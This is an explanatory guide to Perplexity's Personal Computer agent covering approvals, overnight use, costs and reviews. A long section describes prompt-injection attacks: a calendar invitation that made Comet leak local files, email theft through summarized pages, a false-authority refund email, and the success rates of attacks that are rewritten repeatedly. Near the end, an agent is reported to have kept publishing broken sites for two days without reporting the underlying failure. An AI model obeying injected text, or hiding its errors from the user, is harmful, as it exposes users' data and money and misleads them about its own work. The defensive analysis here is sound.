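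Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. So if the translator never wants the agent to do something, such as make a payment from her bank account, giving it no access is safer than counting on herself to refuse each time.

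Even a careful reader sometimes can't judge an action from the prompt because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the necessary information may be somewhere else. "Send overdue.pdf to Marta" looks harmless, but an hour earlier the agent may have put every client's debts in that file, and the translator can't tell without opening it.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent, Claude Code, showed 84% fewer permission prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox. However, a sandbox doesn't make it safe to send an email. The paper also describes approving a whole plan instead of each step, and Perplexity's plan previews can help users catch a bad plan early.

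Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that they tended either to ask very often or to leave the decision to a model whose reasoning users couldn't see. Perplexity's short list of sensitive actions should cause less fatigue than constant prompts. In exchange, the user has to check everything that isn't on the list afterwards. (Hybrid compute and local mode add prompts of their own, about sending data to the cloud.)

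### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It covers Perplexity's Comet rather than Personal Computer, because Perplexity announced Personal Computer ten weeks after the index's cutoff of December 31, 2025.

The Index rated autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Comet got L4–L5, the highest rating in the Index. The Index found no safety evaluations specific to Comet and no testing by outsiders. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* called Comet one of the highest-risk and least transparent browser agents in the Index. Such gaps were common, since 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on outside testing.

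The autonomy rating is less certain than the findings about disclosure. According to the Comet entry, the raters hadn't seen Comet ask for approval. But Perplexity announced in November 2025 that Comet would ask before logging in or buying something, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. The raters looked at documents and demos and didn't run experiments, so they may never have seen Comet reach a login or a purchase.

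The security firm Trail of Bits had also audited Comet before its launch, without the public knowing. It described the audit in February 2026 in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), where Perplexity's security lead said the work had helped the company find and close gaps.

Perplexity has since published an account of Perplexity Computer's security, in May, and details of its new sandbox, in July. Both mostly explain how Perplexity built the system. Someone leaving an agent alone overnight would learn more from a measurement of how often it takes a sensitive action without asking. Perplexity also appointed Ninghui Li, a computer scientist at Purdue University, as the first director of its Secure Intelligence Institute, which will bring together the company's AI safety work, according to ACTION, a research institute that Li also belongs to.

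### A routine for overnight work

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether the user could undo them. The software blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. For the translator, that might mean:

| Allow overnight | Hold until morning | Give no access |
|---|---|---|
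| Read copies of the invoices | Send reminders | Online banking |
| Create new files in one output folder | Move or overwrite the originals | Password and account settings |
| Draft reminders | Delete anything from Downloads | The password manager |
| List the downloads that look unnecessary | Invite other people to meetings | Folders unrelated to the three jobs |

In the evening, she copies the invoices into the agent's folder and sets her connectors to "Always ask". She also tells the agent not to send or delete anything, though she shouldn't rely on that instruction alone. The three jobs should be separate tasks, so that a question about one reminder doesn't hold up the filing. Turning off automatic credit purchases limits how much a runaway task can spend.

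HotHardware reports that the agent works in the background until it needs the user to approve or decide something, so most sensitive actions should wait for her even if she silences its notifications on her phone. Silencing them would be better, because she is unlikely to judge well at half past three whether a reminder is too stern.

In the morning, she reads the activity history before she approves anything, starting with whatever affected other people or online accounts. Repeated attempts at the same step suggest that the agent got stuck, and any website or file unrelated to the three jobs needs an explanation. Then she checks the files. If she gave the agent 14 invoices, it should have returned 14. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than the task required, so she should also look for extra changes in the permitted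 folder.

She then opens each draft and checks the recipient, the amount and the attachment. Approving 12 reminders one at a time is tedious, but each goes to a different client.

**When to stop.** If the agent misfiles an invoice, she can correct the mistake and give a clearer instruction. She should stop the agent if it sent something without asking, used an account it had no reason to use, or did something the history doesn't show. In those cases she can't be sure what else it did.

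**How to revoke access.** After using the kill switch, she should take these steps:

1. Save the history and take screenshots, in case she later needs to explain to a client what happened.
2. Delete scheduled tasks and triggers, so that the agent doesn't start again the next night.
3. Disconnect each connector. Perplexity's instructions are to click the three dots next to the app and choose Disconnect. She should also remove Perplexity from the list of connected apps in her Google account and any other service.
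4. Turn off the app's permissions in the Mac's Privacy & Security settings, where Apple's *Mac User Guide* says users can review them. Accessibility, Full Disk Access, and Files and Folders matter most.
5. Sign out of websites in Comet and unpair the iPhone.
6. Change any password the agent may have seen, using a different device.

If the agent works well for a few weeks, she can let it do more on its own. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit or fatigue, so having read 50 drafts closely and found nothing to change is a better reason to stop checking than having clicked yes 50 times. Even then, she might start by letting the agent move the original invoices on its own, while still approving the reminders.

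## When a web page or message gives the agent false instructions

People can also make an agent go wrong on purpose. Personal Computer reads a lot of text by strangers, including web pages, emails and calendar invitations, and any of it can contain instructions meant for the agent. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. An attacker only has to write text that the agent will read, and doesn't need a virus or a stolen password.

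Suppose the owner of a small guesthouse has the agent read booking enquiries, check them against her calendar and draft replies. One enquiry contains an extra paragraph with instructions for any AI system that reads it to send the guest list to another address.

### Why the agent can't simply ignore it

An ordinary email program is safe from that paragraph because it displays messages without acting on them. An agent uses a model to decide what to do. Before each step, the harness gives the model one long text that includes Perplexity's standing instructions, the owner's request, the results of earlier steps and the email the agent has just opened. The model processes this text as a single sequence of tokens and works out what should come next. Nothing in that process reliably separates the owner's instructions from the stranger's text, which the model should treat only as information.

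Developers add labels to show where each part of the model's input begins, and they train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But the labels are text too, and the training only makes the right response more likely. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of language models. It counts every tool that fetches web pages or attaches untrusted files, such as PDFs, as a way for false instructions to reach the model.

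The agent can't disregard every instruction it finds in an email, because the owner wants it to follow some of them. For example, a guest might write "please send the invoice to my employer."

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

An injection can do the most damage when an agent reads untrusted content, can see private data and can send data out, a combination Adversa AI calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. For example, the agent can't leak the guest list if it can't open the list or can't contact anyone.

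Perplexity Computer has all three abilities by default, according to Adversa AI. It reads web pages, calendar entries and documents from strangers. Its connectors can reach email, cloud files and customer records. It can also send email, post messages and open web addresses. The request to open an address can carry information to whoever runs the site, so a rule against sending email doesn't stop the agent from sending data out this way.

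Personal Computer adds the Mac's files to the private data the agent can read, and Messages to the ways it can send that data out. An injection could also do harm without stealing data, for example by making the agent delete a booking or recommend a bad supplier.

### The calendar invitation that exposed local files

Researchers have shown several times that such attacks could work against Comet. In August 2025 the browser company Brave found that Comet passed web pages to its model without separating them from the user's request (Willison, *Agentic Browser Security*, 2025). *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that in Brave's demonstrations, asking for a summary of a page could lead the agent to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

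In March 2026, the security company Zenity Labs disclosed the case most relevant to Personal Computer. A calendar invitation could lead Comet's agent to leak files from the user's computer. The user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that Comet displayed a warning after the data had already been sent in one version of the demonstration, and displayed none in another.

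Zenity reported the problem on October 22, 2025, and Perplexity classified it as critical. Perplexity issued a fix on January 23, 2026, but four days later Zenity reported a way around it. Perplexity released another fix on February 11, more than three and a half months after the first report, and Zenity confirmed on February 13 that it worked.

Perplexity fixed this by changing Comet's code so that the user can still open local files in the browser but the agent can't, whatever it has read. This was a good fix because it didn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. Zenity called it a hard boundary. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation, which Zenity considered useful but softer.

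This flaw was in Comet, and Perplexity hadn't yet announced Personal Computer when Zenity confirmed the fix. It matters to Personal Computer's users because their agent also reads invitations and can operate Comet. Perplexity can't protect them in quite the same way, because Personal Computer is meant to work with local files, which a browser agent can usually do without. The limits have to come from the folders and permissions the owner chose at setup.

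Adversa AI's profile covers the cloud agent and the Mac extension. It lists flaws in Comet and in Perplexity's shared chat links, but none in Personal Computer itself. This is only mildly reassuring, because the latest dated source it cites is from May, when outsiders had been able to test the Mac version for about a month.

### What Perplexity's defences can stop

When Trail of Bits audited Comet in April 2025, it demonstrated four ways a malicious page could extract a user's Gmail messages if the user asked for a summary of the page. An audit like this helps a company fix the flaws testers find, but it can't prove there are no others. Zenity reported the invitation problem six months later.

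Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the work:

- Map how data moves through the system before release, to find routes that an attacker could use.
- Keep the system's instructions, the user's requests and outside content at separate levels of trust, to make it harder for a stranger's text to pass as an order.
- Test the system regularly with a collection of known injections, to catch old weaknesses that have come back.
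- Give the agent only the permissions its job requires, to limit what a successful attack can reach.
- Check and monitor what the agent reads, as with any other untrusted input, to block some attacks on arrival.

Perplexity has to carry out most of these measures. The guesthouse owner can apply the one about permissions herself, and only that one still helps after an injection has worked.

Perplexity's main tool for blocking injections before the agent acts on them is BrowseSafe, a detector released in November 2025 that examines outside content. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) reported an F1 score of 90.4% on a test they had built, compared with 86.3% for the best general-purpose model they tried. But the security company Lasso found that the detector passed about 36% of the malicious prompts it tried as safe, according to Underhill (2026) in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe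 Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*. Both figures can be right, because Lasso was looking for attacks that BrowseSafe would miss.

In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, introduced a harder test and two much smaller detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. Most of the injections in the test came from real websites. For each page with an injection, the researchers made a clean copy that was otherwise the same, so a detector couldn't score well just by recognising suspicious-looking sites. The results depend on the form in which the detector receives the page. (The share of missed injections follows from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.)

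| Form of the page | Injections missed | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HTML, the page's source code | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Markdown, a simplified text version | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Accessibility tree, a list of the page's parts made for screen readers | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Screenshot | 7.2% | 6.1% |

These are good results. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model in the test, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. But the small detectors had an advantage because they had trained on other pages from the same collection. Comet's agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, so the screenshot row may be a better guide to its protection than the HTML row. Personal Computer may not use these detectors yet.

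False alarms matter because most pages are harmless. To build the test, Chen and colleagues started with about 603,000 pages that a classifier had flagged while a deployed browser agent was at work, plus a large sample that matched suspicious patterns. Three frontier models voted on each page, and only 58,036 were kept as real injections. Even if all of those came from the flagged pages, roughly nine in ten of the classifier's flags were false alarms by that standard. To keep false alarms rare, a detector's makers have to let some attacks through.

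The cloud sandbox acts later, containing any malicious program that an injection makes the agent write. It also keeps passwords and keys out of that program's reach. According to SiliconANGLE, many ready-made sandboxes that Perplexity evaluated didn't do this. But the cloud sandbox can't stop the agent from sending out the guest list through the Gmail connector.

Adversa AI gave Perplexity no points for checking what the agent sends out, because it found no documented filter for private data in outgoing messages. Hybrid compute's Privacy Gate doesn't fill this gap, because it isn't designed to check emails the agent sends to strangers.

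### How often attacks succeed

Injections are rare on the open web, and most are crude. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Website operators had placed four-fifths of these injections themselves, often to keep AI systems from using their content or to expose automated visitors. Many just told the model to do something silly, such as return random numbers.

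In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the injections worked at most 8% of the time, a rate seen with smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models could see the page's structure, the rate was about 1% or less. These figures cover only injections found by searching a crawl of public pages for known phrases, so they leave out attacks with unusual wording and private ones, such as an email written for one guesthouse.

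Attacks work better when people are determined to make them succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest.

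Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages. The participant could write one piece of what the agent would read, such as a marketing email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In the inbox scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user would learn about the deadline only after missing it.

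Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Every model failed, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike a stranger writing to the guesthouse, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange.

In the competition, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Because Perplexity's agent uses several models, a malicious page may reach a subagent that is easier to mislead than the orchestrator, and the orchestrator then relies on that subagent's report.

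Local mode helps only by limiting how data can get out, because keeping a model on the Mac doesn't make it harder to mislead. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a collection of successful attacks, 53% worked on an older and much larger Qwen model, compared with 2.5% on Opus 4.5. The Qwen models in local mode may do better or worse.

Chen and colleagues measured how often injections succeed when an attacker keeps trying. They took injections from real websites and ran them on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. After each failure, other AI models analyzed the failure and rewrote the injection. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With rewriting, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% for the other five models.

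GPT-5.5's result is especially relevant because it became Perplexity's default orchestrator in May. The model resisted attacks better when they required it to change something, such as a file or a setting, than when they only required a false answer. Attacks that required a change succeeded on 29% of tasks.

These rates are not directly comparable with the competition's much lower ones. Chen and colleagues measured the share of tasks on which any attempt succeeded, while the competition's rates are the share of all attempts that succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed 27% of the time. At 8.5% per attempt, at least one would almost always succeed.

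An attacker can make sixty-four attempts with feedback by buying a subscription and practising on their own agent, without ever seeing how the guesthouse's agent responds. An owner who emails herself a mock attack and sees the agent ignore it has therefore learned very little, because a real attacker may have refined theirs over many attempts.

Models can also follow injections that they are able to recognise as attacks. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model identified it as an attack when Chen and colleagues asked it separately. This is a good argument for a separate detector that only looks for attacks, even though the agent's own model may be more capable.

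### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

Better models and detectors should lower these rates, but *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that these improvements can't bring the rates to zero without making agents much less useful.

They think the usual picture of instructions hidden in data leaves out the harder cases. One of their examples is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The wording isn't suspicious. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the statement is true, which the agent can't tell from the email alone. An agent that refuses to rely on such statements is safe from false ones, but it also ignores real approvals.

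The formal version compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the request is genuine, and in the other an attacker has made it up. The agent must therefore carry out the request with the same probability, p, in both. The attack then succeeds with probability p, and the agent wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. A more intelligent model has the same problem, because it also lacks the information to tell the two situations apart.

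Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an assistant whose user hadn't authorised it to reply. The attacking model could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three runs. It got the assistant to send something in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the original emails. Two detectors made by Meta did about as well as guessing at telling emails with false claims of authority from neutral ones.

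The proof applies only when the agent can't tell the two situations apart, as the paper acknowledges. The agent often can if it has a way to check, such as looking up the approval in the company's records, verifying the sender's identity or asking the user. In the experiment, the assistant had no way to verify what it read, and the attacking model had access to the assistant's standing instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that defences aren't futile, but they argue that attackers can invent new stories indefinitely, while each kind of check covers only some of them.

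OpenAI took a similar view of agentic browsers in December 2025, saying that such flaws are "unlikely to ever" be fully solved but that training and safeguards around the model could reduce the danger, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*.

Others put more hope in the software around the model. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues say that making one model more resistant is useful but often insufficient, and study the security of the whole system instead. Willison doubts that agentic browser extensions can be safe, but considers CaMeL a credible approach. CaMeL is a protective layer around a model, designed to keep the system secure even if an attacker controls the model.

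Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would reply that strict isolation also blocks some legitimate work. They are right, but how much that matters depends on the job. If the guesthouse's agent can't issue a refund based on an email, the owner has to spend a minute checking the booking, which is much better than paying a stranger. "Always vulnerable" fairly describes an agent that acts alone on claims it can't check, but it is much less true of one that has to stop before doing anything expensive.

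### Limiting the damage when an attack works

The owner should assume that an injection will occasionally succeed, and arrange the work to limit the damage. The best way is to avoid giving any single task all three dangerous abilities.

| Task | Text from strangers | Private data | Ability to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read enquiries and draft replies | Yes | Only a list of free dates | Drafts only, though web access remains |
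| Update guest records and accounts | No | Yes | None needed |
| Send replies that the owner has read | Only what is quoted in the reply | Only what is in the reply | Yes, with approval |

Web access is hard to do without, so it is more reliable to keep private data away from the agent when it handles the enquiries. The owner can use a separate email address for them, so that the agent doesn't see her other emails, and keep the guest records outside the folders it can access.

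Starting a new task isn't enough to separate the work if the same connectors stay on. The agent's memory also carries over, so a false detail from an enquiry could affect a later task. A second Perplexity account, used from a separate macOS account, would keep connectors and files apart. But it would need its own subscription, so many owners will prefer to disconnect whatever the current task doesn't require.

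The owner should also sign out of her bank and any other site the agent doesn't need in Comet. The Decoder reports that users can also block sensitive sites in Comet's assistant settings. Zenity found a related flaw that let an attacker use Comet to get into a password manager if the user was already signed in. 1Password has since added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation, but users have to switch them on.

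Scans of guests' passports and plain-text files of passwords and recovery codes shouldn't be in any folder the agent can open. If the agent has to buy things, a prepaid card with a small balance limits what an attacker can spend.

Stating the limits of the job in the request also helps. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models 100 email threads, each containing one authorised and one unauthorised request but no attack. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of them. When the instructions added that outside communication required the user's approval, GPT-5.4 carried out none of the unauthorised requests, but an older model, GPT-5.2, still carried out 12%. "Don't send anything to anyone outside the guesthouse without asking me" is therefore worth typing, as long as the agent's permissions would also limit the harm if it ignored the instruction.

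Approval prompts offer further protection if the owner reads them closely. If the agent asks to send a reply to an enquiry about a double room with the guest list attached, she should refuse and revoke the agent's access before investigating.

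## What it costs and whether the work is worth it

The user pays for a subscription, a Mac that stays on, its electricity, and credits for the work that runs in Perplexity's cloud. Reading every approval prompt closely also takes time.

### Subscriptions and credits

Under the March terms reported by The Next Web, Personal Computer cost $200 a month with 10,000 credits. With a $599 Mac mini, the first year came to $2,999, before electricity and extra credits. The $599 model was Apple's cheapest Mac mini at the time, according to MacRumors' *Apple Just Raised the Mac Mini's Starting Price* (2026).

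By late 2026 there were cheaper ways to start. Vargas (2026), whose agency builds custom AI agents for businesses, gives the prices below in *Perplexity Computer Review (2026)*. The credit figures come from Perplexity's help page.

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits included | One-time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | No monthly credits, but some weekly usage since November | 4,000 credits |
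| Max | $200 | 10,000 a month | 35,000 credits |
| Enterprise Pro | $40 per person | 500 a month | None listed |
| Enterprise Max | $325 per person | 15,000 a month | None listed |

Product manager Karo Zieminski says Pro's weekly usage began on November 9. According to earlier guides, Pro subscribers must buy credits for everything once the bonus is gone. Subscribers can check their current balance on their account's usage page.

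A hundred credits cost $1, so the 10,000 included with Max are worth $100. A Pro subscriber who buys 10,000 credits pays $120 a month in total, $80 less than Max's $200. The difference stays the same with heavier use because subscribers to both plans pay the same price for additional credits. Max's larger bonus offsets about four months of that difference, but only for someone who can use 35,000 credits in the 30 days before they expire.

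Max has higher spending limits than Pro, as well as priority support. Sugue reports that individual Max subscribers can also use Teammates, a research preview that isn't available on Pro. But for someone who only wants Personal Computer, Pro with purchased credits is cheaper.

Paying for Max by the year costs $2,000, which saves $400 over paying monthly. It is a poor way to start, because most customers have only 48 hours to ask for a refund on an annual plan. On a monthly plan they have 24 hours. Customers in the EU, the UK and Turkey have 14 days, and those in Brazil and South Korea have seven. Perplexity also warns that Pro subscribers who upgrade through a mobile app get a second subscription, so it is better to upgrade on the website.

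Unused monthly credits expire at the end of each billing cycle. Purchased credits last until the user has gone a year without using the agent. It is unclear whether customers keep purchased credits after cancelling. One part of the help page says the credits stay in the account for up to a year, but another says the customer forfeits them, so it is safest to use them up before cancelling.

In September, Perplexity also began charging credits when Comet controls web pages, which annoyed Pro subscribers who were already paying for the browser's features, according to *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser* (Cubbins, 2026). A task that fills in forms on a website with no connector now uses the same credit balance as research.

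### The first year for two users

The first user buys the cheapest M6 Mac mini, runs everything on cloud models, and stays within the Max plan's monthly credits. The second wants local mode for most of the work, subscribes to the Pro plan, and buys 2,000 credits a month for web research.

The M6 Mac mini starts at $899 and the M5 Pro version at $1,699 (MacRumors, 2026). The M5 Pro starts with 24GB of memory, but local mode needs at least 36GB. Travis Media lists M6 memory upgrades at $200 per 8GB. At that rate, upgrading an M5 Pro to 64GB would add $1,000, for a total of about $2,700. Apple's actual price may be higher, since the 64GB model that Travis Media lists also has a faster processor and more storage.

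The electricity costs in the table are based on an average of 10 watts for the first Mac, 30 watts for the second, and a price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 10 watts, the first Mac would use about 88 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $18.

| First-year cost | Basic Mac mini, cloud models | Large Mac mini, mostly local models |
|---|---|---|
| Mac | $899 | about $2,700 |
| Subscription | $2,400 (Max) | $240 (Pro) |
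| Extra credits | $0 | $240 |
| Electricity | $18 | $53 |
| **Total** | **$3,317** | **about $3,230** |

These totals leave out sales tax, the bonus credits and Pro's weekly usage. The totals are close, but most of the first user's money goes on a subscription that costs the same in the second year. The second user's costs fall to about $530 that year.

That comparison makes the local setup look better than it is, because the first user could switch to Pro, buy 10,000 credits a month and pay about $2,360 in the first year. Engadget reports that Perplexity promotes hybrid compute partly as a way to save on cloud models. But the larger Mac costs about $1,800 more than the basic one, which is enough to buy 180,000 credits. Someone who would otherwise use 6,000 credits a month would need two and a half years to recover the difference, even if the local model could do all of that work, so privacy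 is a better reason than savings to buy the extra memory.

Hybrid compute needs less memory. An M6 with 32GB costs $1,299, which would lower the second user's first-year cost to about $1,830. Anyone who already owns a suitable Mac avoids the largest one-time cost.

### Why the price of a task is hard to predict

Perplexity says a multi-step report typically uses 350 to 950 credits, a larger task such as a branded pitch deck uses 875 to 2,275, and the largest projects use 2,400 to 9,800. The page gives two conflicting ranges for light tasks, 15 to 70 credits and 100 to 350.

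Users' own records are more helpful. The table draws on Vargas's tests and three other accounts. *I Tested Perplexity Computer Hard. Here’s How I’d Save Credits Now* (Karo, 2026) logs the first weeks after launch. *How I Am Testing Perplexity Computer Without Replacing Claude Code* (Wyndo, 2026) describes automating parts of a newsletter business. *Perplexity Computer Review* (Moore, 2026) describes trying to build a website.

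| Task | User | Credits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe an image for readers who can't see it | Karo | 31 | $0.31 |
| Research three topics at once | Vargas | 73 | $0.73 |
| Record statistics for up to five social media posts | Wyndo | 200 | $2.00 |
| Build and publish a simple dashboard | Vargas | 295 | $2.95 |
| Compare two AI agents, using three models | Wyndo | 300 | $3.00 |
| Write an 18-page report on five software products | Vargas | 810 | $8.10 |
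| Build one web page | Moore | 10,000 | $100 |
| Find and fix bugs in 280,000 lines of code | A Reddit user, cited by Karo | 23,000 | $230 |

Vargas's two research jobs sound alike, and both used several parallel subagents, but one cost 11 times as much as the other. The more expensive one had to collect prices, product updates and customer reviews for each of the five products and then write a long document. If a user types "research my competitors", the agent decides which of these jobs to do.

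The cost also depends on the model. Wyndo's 200-credit job ran on GPT-5.5, and Wyndo estimated that it would cost 30% to 50% less on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The least obvious cause is the length of the conversation. The agent normally resends the whole conversation with every call to a model, so each step costs more than the last. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens. Over 20 steps the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens. Over 40 steps it reads 820,000, so a task that takes twice as many steps as expected requires almost four times as much reading. Summarising the earlier steps reduces the amount of reading, but the user can't know in advance how many steps a task will take.

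In *Why Your Perplexity Credits Vanish (and How to Make 10K Last)*, Karo Zieminski (2026) ran the same website audit in a new thread and at the fiftieth message of a long one. The audit used about 40 credits in the new thread and 200 to 320 in the long one, with equally good results. Starting a new thread for each unrelated job is therefore an easy way to save money.

Small amounts also add up when a task repeats. Wyndo's job runs every morning and uses about 6,000 credits ($60) a month to add at most five rows a day to a spreadsheet. It also needs a computer that stays on, because the agent has to use Comet to read some of the figures, which only the account's owner can see. Vargas's daily news brief used 817 credits in two days, including setup, and canceling it used another 29. At that rate, a month of briefs would use more than Max's allowance.

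Perplexity's plan previews and effort setting (Light, Standard, High, Ultra or Custom) help somewhat, and since May users have also been able to watch the credit count while the agent works. But the previews don't fix the price, and Karo found that the cost of individual tasks still fluctuates.

The user can get a better estimate by testing a small sample. Before giving the agent 300 receipts, they can give it ten, look up the cost in the thread's Usage menu, and multiply by 30 for a rough figure. Splitting the receipts into several threads should keep the real cost close to that figure.

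### When a task runs away

Moore's web page cost so much because of an error the agent didn't report. While it was setting up the site, a software installation failed in the cloud sandbox, so the agent couldn't test the site there. Instead, it kept publishing broken versions to Vercel, a web hosting service, to see whether they worked. This went on for two days and used 10,000 credits. After Moore found the failed installation in the logs and fixed it by hand, the agent's work improved greatly.

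Moore put the cost at $200, but 10,000 credits cost $100 at Perplexity's current rate. Moore also works for Builder.io, which sells a competing way to build websites. The account is still convincing because Moore explains exactly what went wrong and praises the agent for other work. Vargas mentions a reviewer who lost 10,000 credits when publishing through Vercel failed, which may be the same incident.

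A developer could find that error, but a less technical user would have to notice that credit use keeps rising while the number of finished files stays the same, and that the agent keeps reporting new fixes for the same fault. On a Mac, for example, the agent might repeatedly try to save a document in an app that needs someone to sign in first.

The Reddit user's bug hunt took about 40 minutes and used 15,000 credits before it finished. Someone who checks once an hour could miss a task like that entirely, so the limits need to be in place before it starts.

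Automatic refills are off by default, and anyone who turns them on can set a monthly maximum. Max accounts also have a monthly cap on credit purchases, which starts at $200 and can go up to $5,000. The cap limits only new charges, so a runaway task could still use up the 10,000 credits that come with the plan. Vargas objects that there is no limit for a single task. A Pro subscriber can get close to one by leaving refills off and buying only the credits the job should need. If the account holds 1,000 credits, a task that goes wrong overnight should cost about $10.

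It could cost somewhat more. Perplexity says in one place that tasks pause when the credits run out. In another, it says that a task already under way runs to the end and leaves a negative balance, which the next refill or monthly allowance pays off.

Perplexity refunds credits when a task fails because of an error on Perplexity's side, such as a sandbox fault or a network failure. It doesn't refund them for a disappointing result, a higher price than expected, or a task the user stopped partway. Moore's failed installation might qualify as a sandbox error, so it is worth sending support the task's web address after a similar failure. Even without a refund, it makes sense to stop a stuck task early, because the agent is unlikely to produce anything that justifies the credits already spent.

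### The $1.6 million claim

Perplexity's estimate of the agent's value is far higher than these costs. In March, NeuronFeed reported the company's claim that Computer had saved its internal teams $1.6 million in labour costs and done 3.25 years of work in four weeks. Perplexity based this on more than 16,000 queries, so the claimed saving is about $100 per query.

Perplexity compared the queries with benchmarks from McKinsey, Harvard, MIT and BCG. It apparently used these to estimate how long similar work would have taken people, rather than timing its staff with and without the agent. The result therefore depends on what it counted as a year of work and how it valued an hour.

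| | If a year is 2,000 working hours | If a year is a calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| Total time saved | 6,500 hours | 28,470 hours |
| Time saved per query | 24 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Value of an hour | $246 | $56 |

The working year is the more natural reading, and it puts the value of an employee's time at almost half a million dollars a year. The other reading gives $56 an hour, which is plausible for office work, but 28,470 hours is more than 14 years of full-time work for one person, and a company with that result would surely have advertised 14 years. The higher figure may reflect what consultants charge, since McKinsey and BCG are consulting firms, but few Mac mini buyers pay that much for help with their files.

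A larger problem with the 24-minute estimate is that it assumes a person would otherwise have done the task. People ask an agent for many things they would otherwise have skipped, and producing a report nobody needed saves no labour. Someone may also send several queries for one piece of work because the first answer was wrong. The benchmarks don't measure how long employees spent writing requests, checking answers and fixing mistakes.

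Suppose that half of the 16,000 queries replaced real work and saved 24 minutes each, and that every query took ten minutes to write and check. The net saving would be about 35,000 minutes (195,000 less 160,000). At $60 an hour, that is worth $35,000, about 2% of Perplexity's figure. These assumptions are invented and could be too harsh, but the published method can't rule them out.

The people in the study also worked for the company that makes the agent. Unlike a bookkeeper trying it at home, they could learn its weaknesses from the company's engineers and had good reason to use it often.

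### What long-term users found

Karo's nine-month review, from November 2026, covers a much longer period than most tests of the product.

| Category | Karo's score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Turning research into a finished document | 9/10 | Subagents work in parallel, sources are cited, and the output is real files |
| Building small apps and dashboards | 7/10 | First versions come quickly, but publishing them can be expensive |
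| Automation and recurring work | 7/10 | It works, but runs need checking |
| Privacy and security | 7/10 | Local mode and the sandbox help, but Perplexity keeps consumers' data by default |
| Predictable costs | 5/10 | Previews and caps help only partly |
| Overall | 7.5/10 | Worth it for research-heavy work that the user reviews |

These scores come from one person, Karo, who writes about AI products for a living and enjoys experimenting with them. That experimenting used up 45,000 credits in the first weeks, including the launch bonus, and Karo had to buy more because two automations used far more than expected. Karo recommends the agent to founders, analysts and writers, and advises against it for developers who need a firm price per task.

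The other reviewers mostly agree about what the agent does well. Vargas's 18-page report took 15 minutes and cost $8.10, for work that would have taken a research analyst several hours. Moore found the agent excellent at research, reports and scheduling, even though the website went badly. A week after launch, Moore also tested a handful of connectors and found significant problems. The Vercel connector needed a new sign-in every session, and the one for Ahrefs, a marketing tool, returned only part of the data. By November, Vargas thought the Gmail, Slack and Notion connectors worked well but less common ones were still unreliable.

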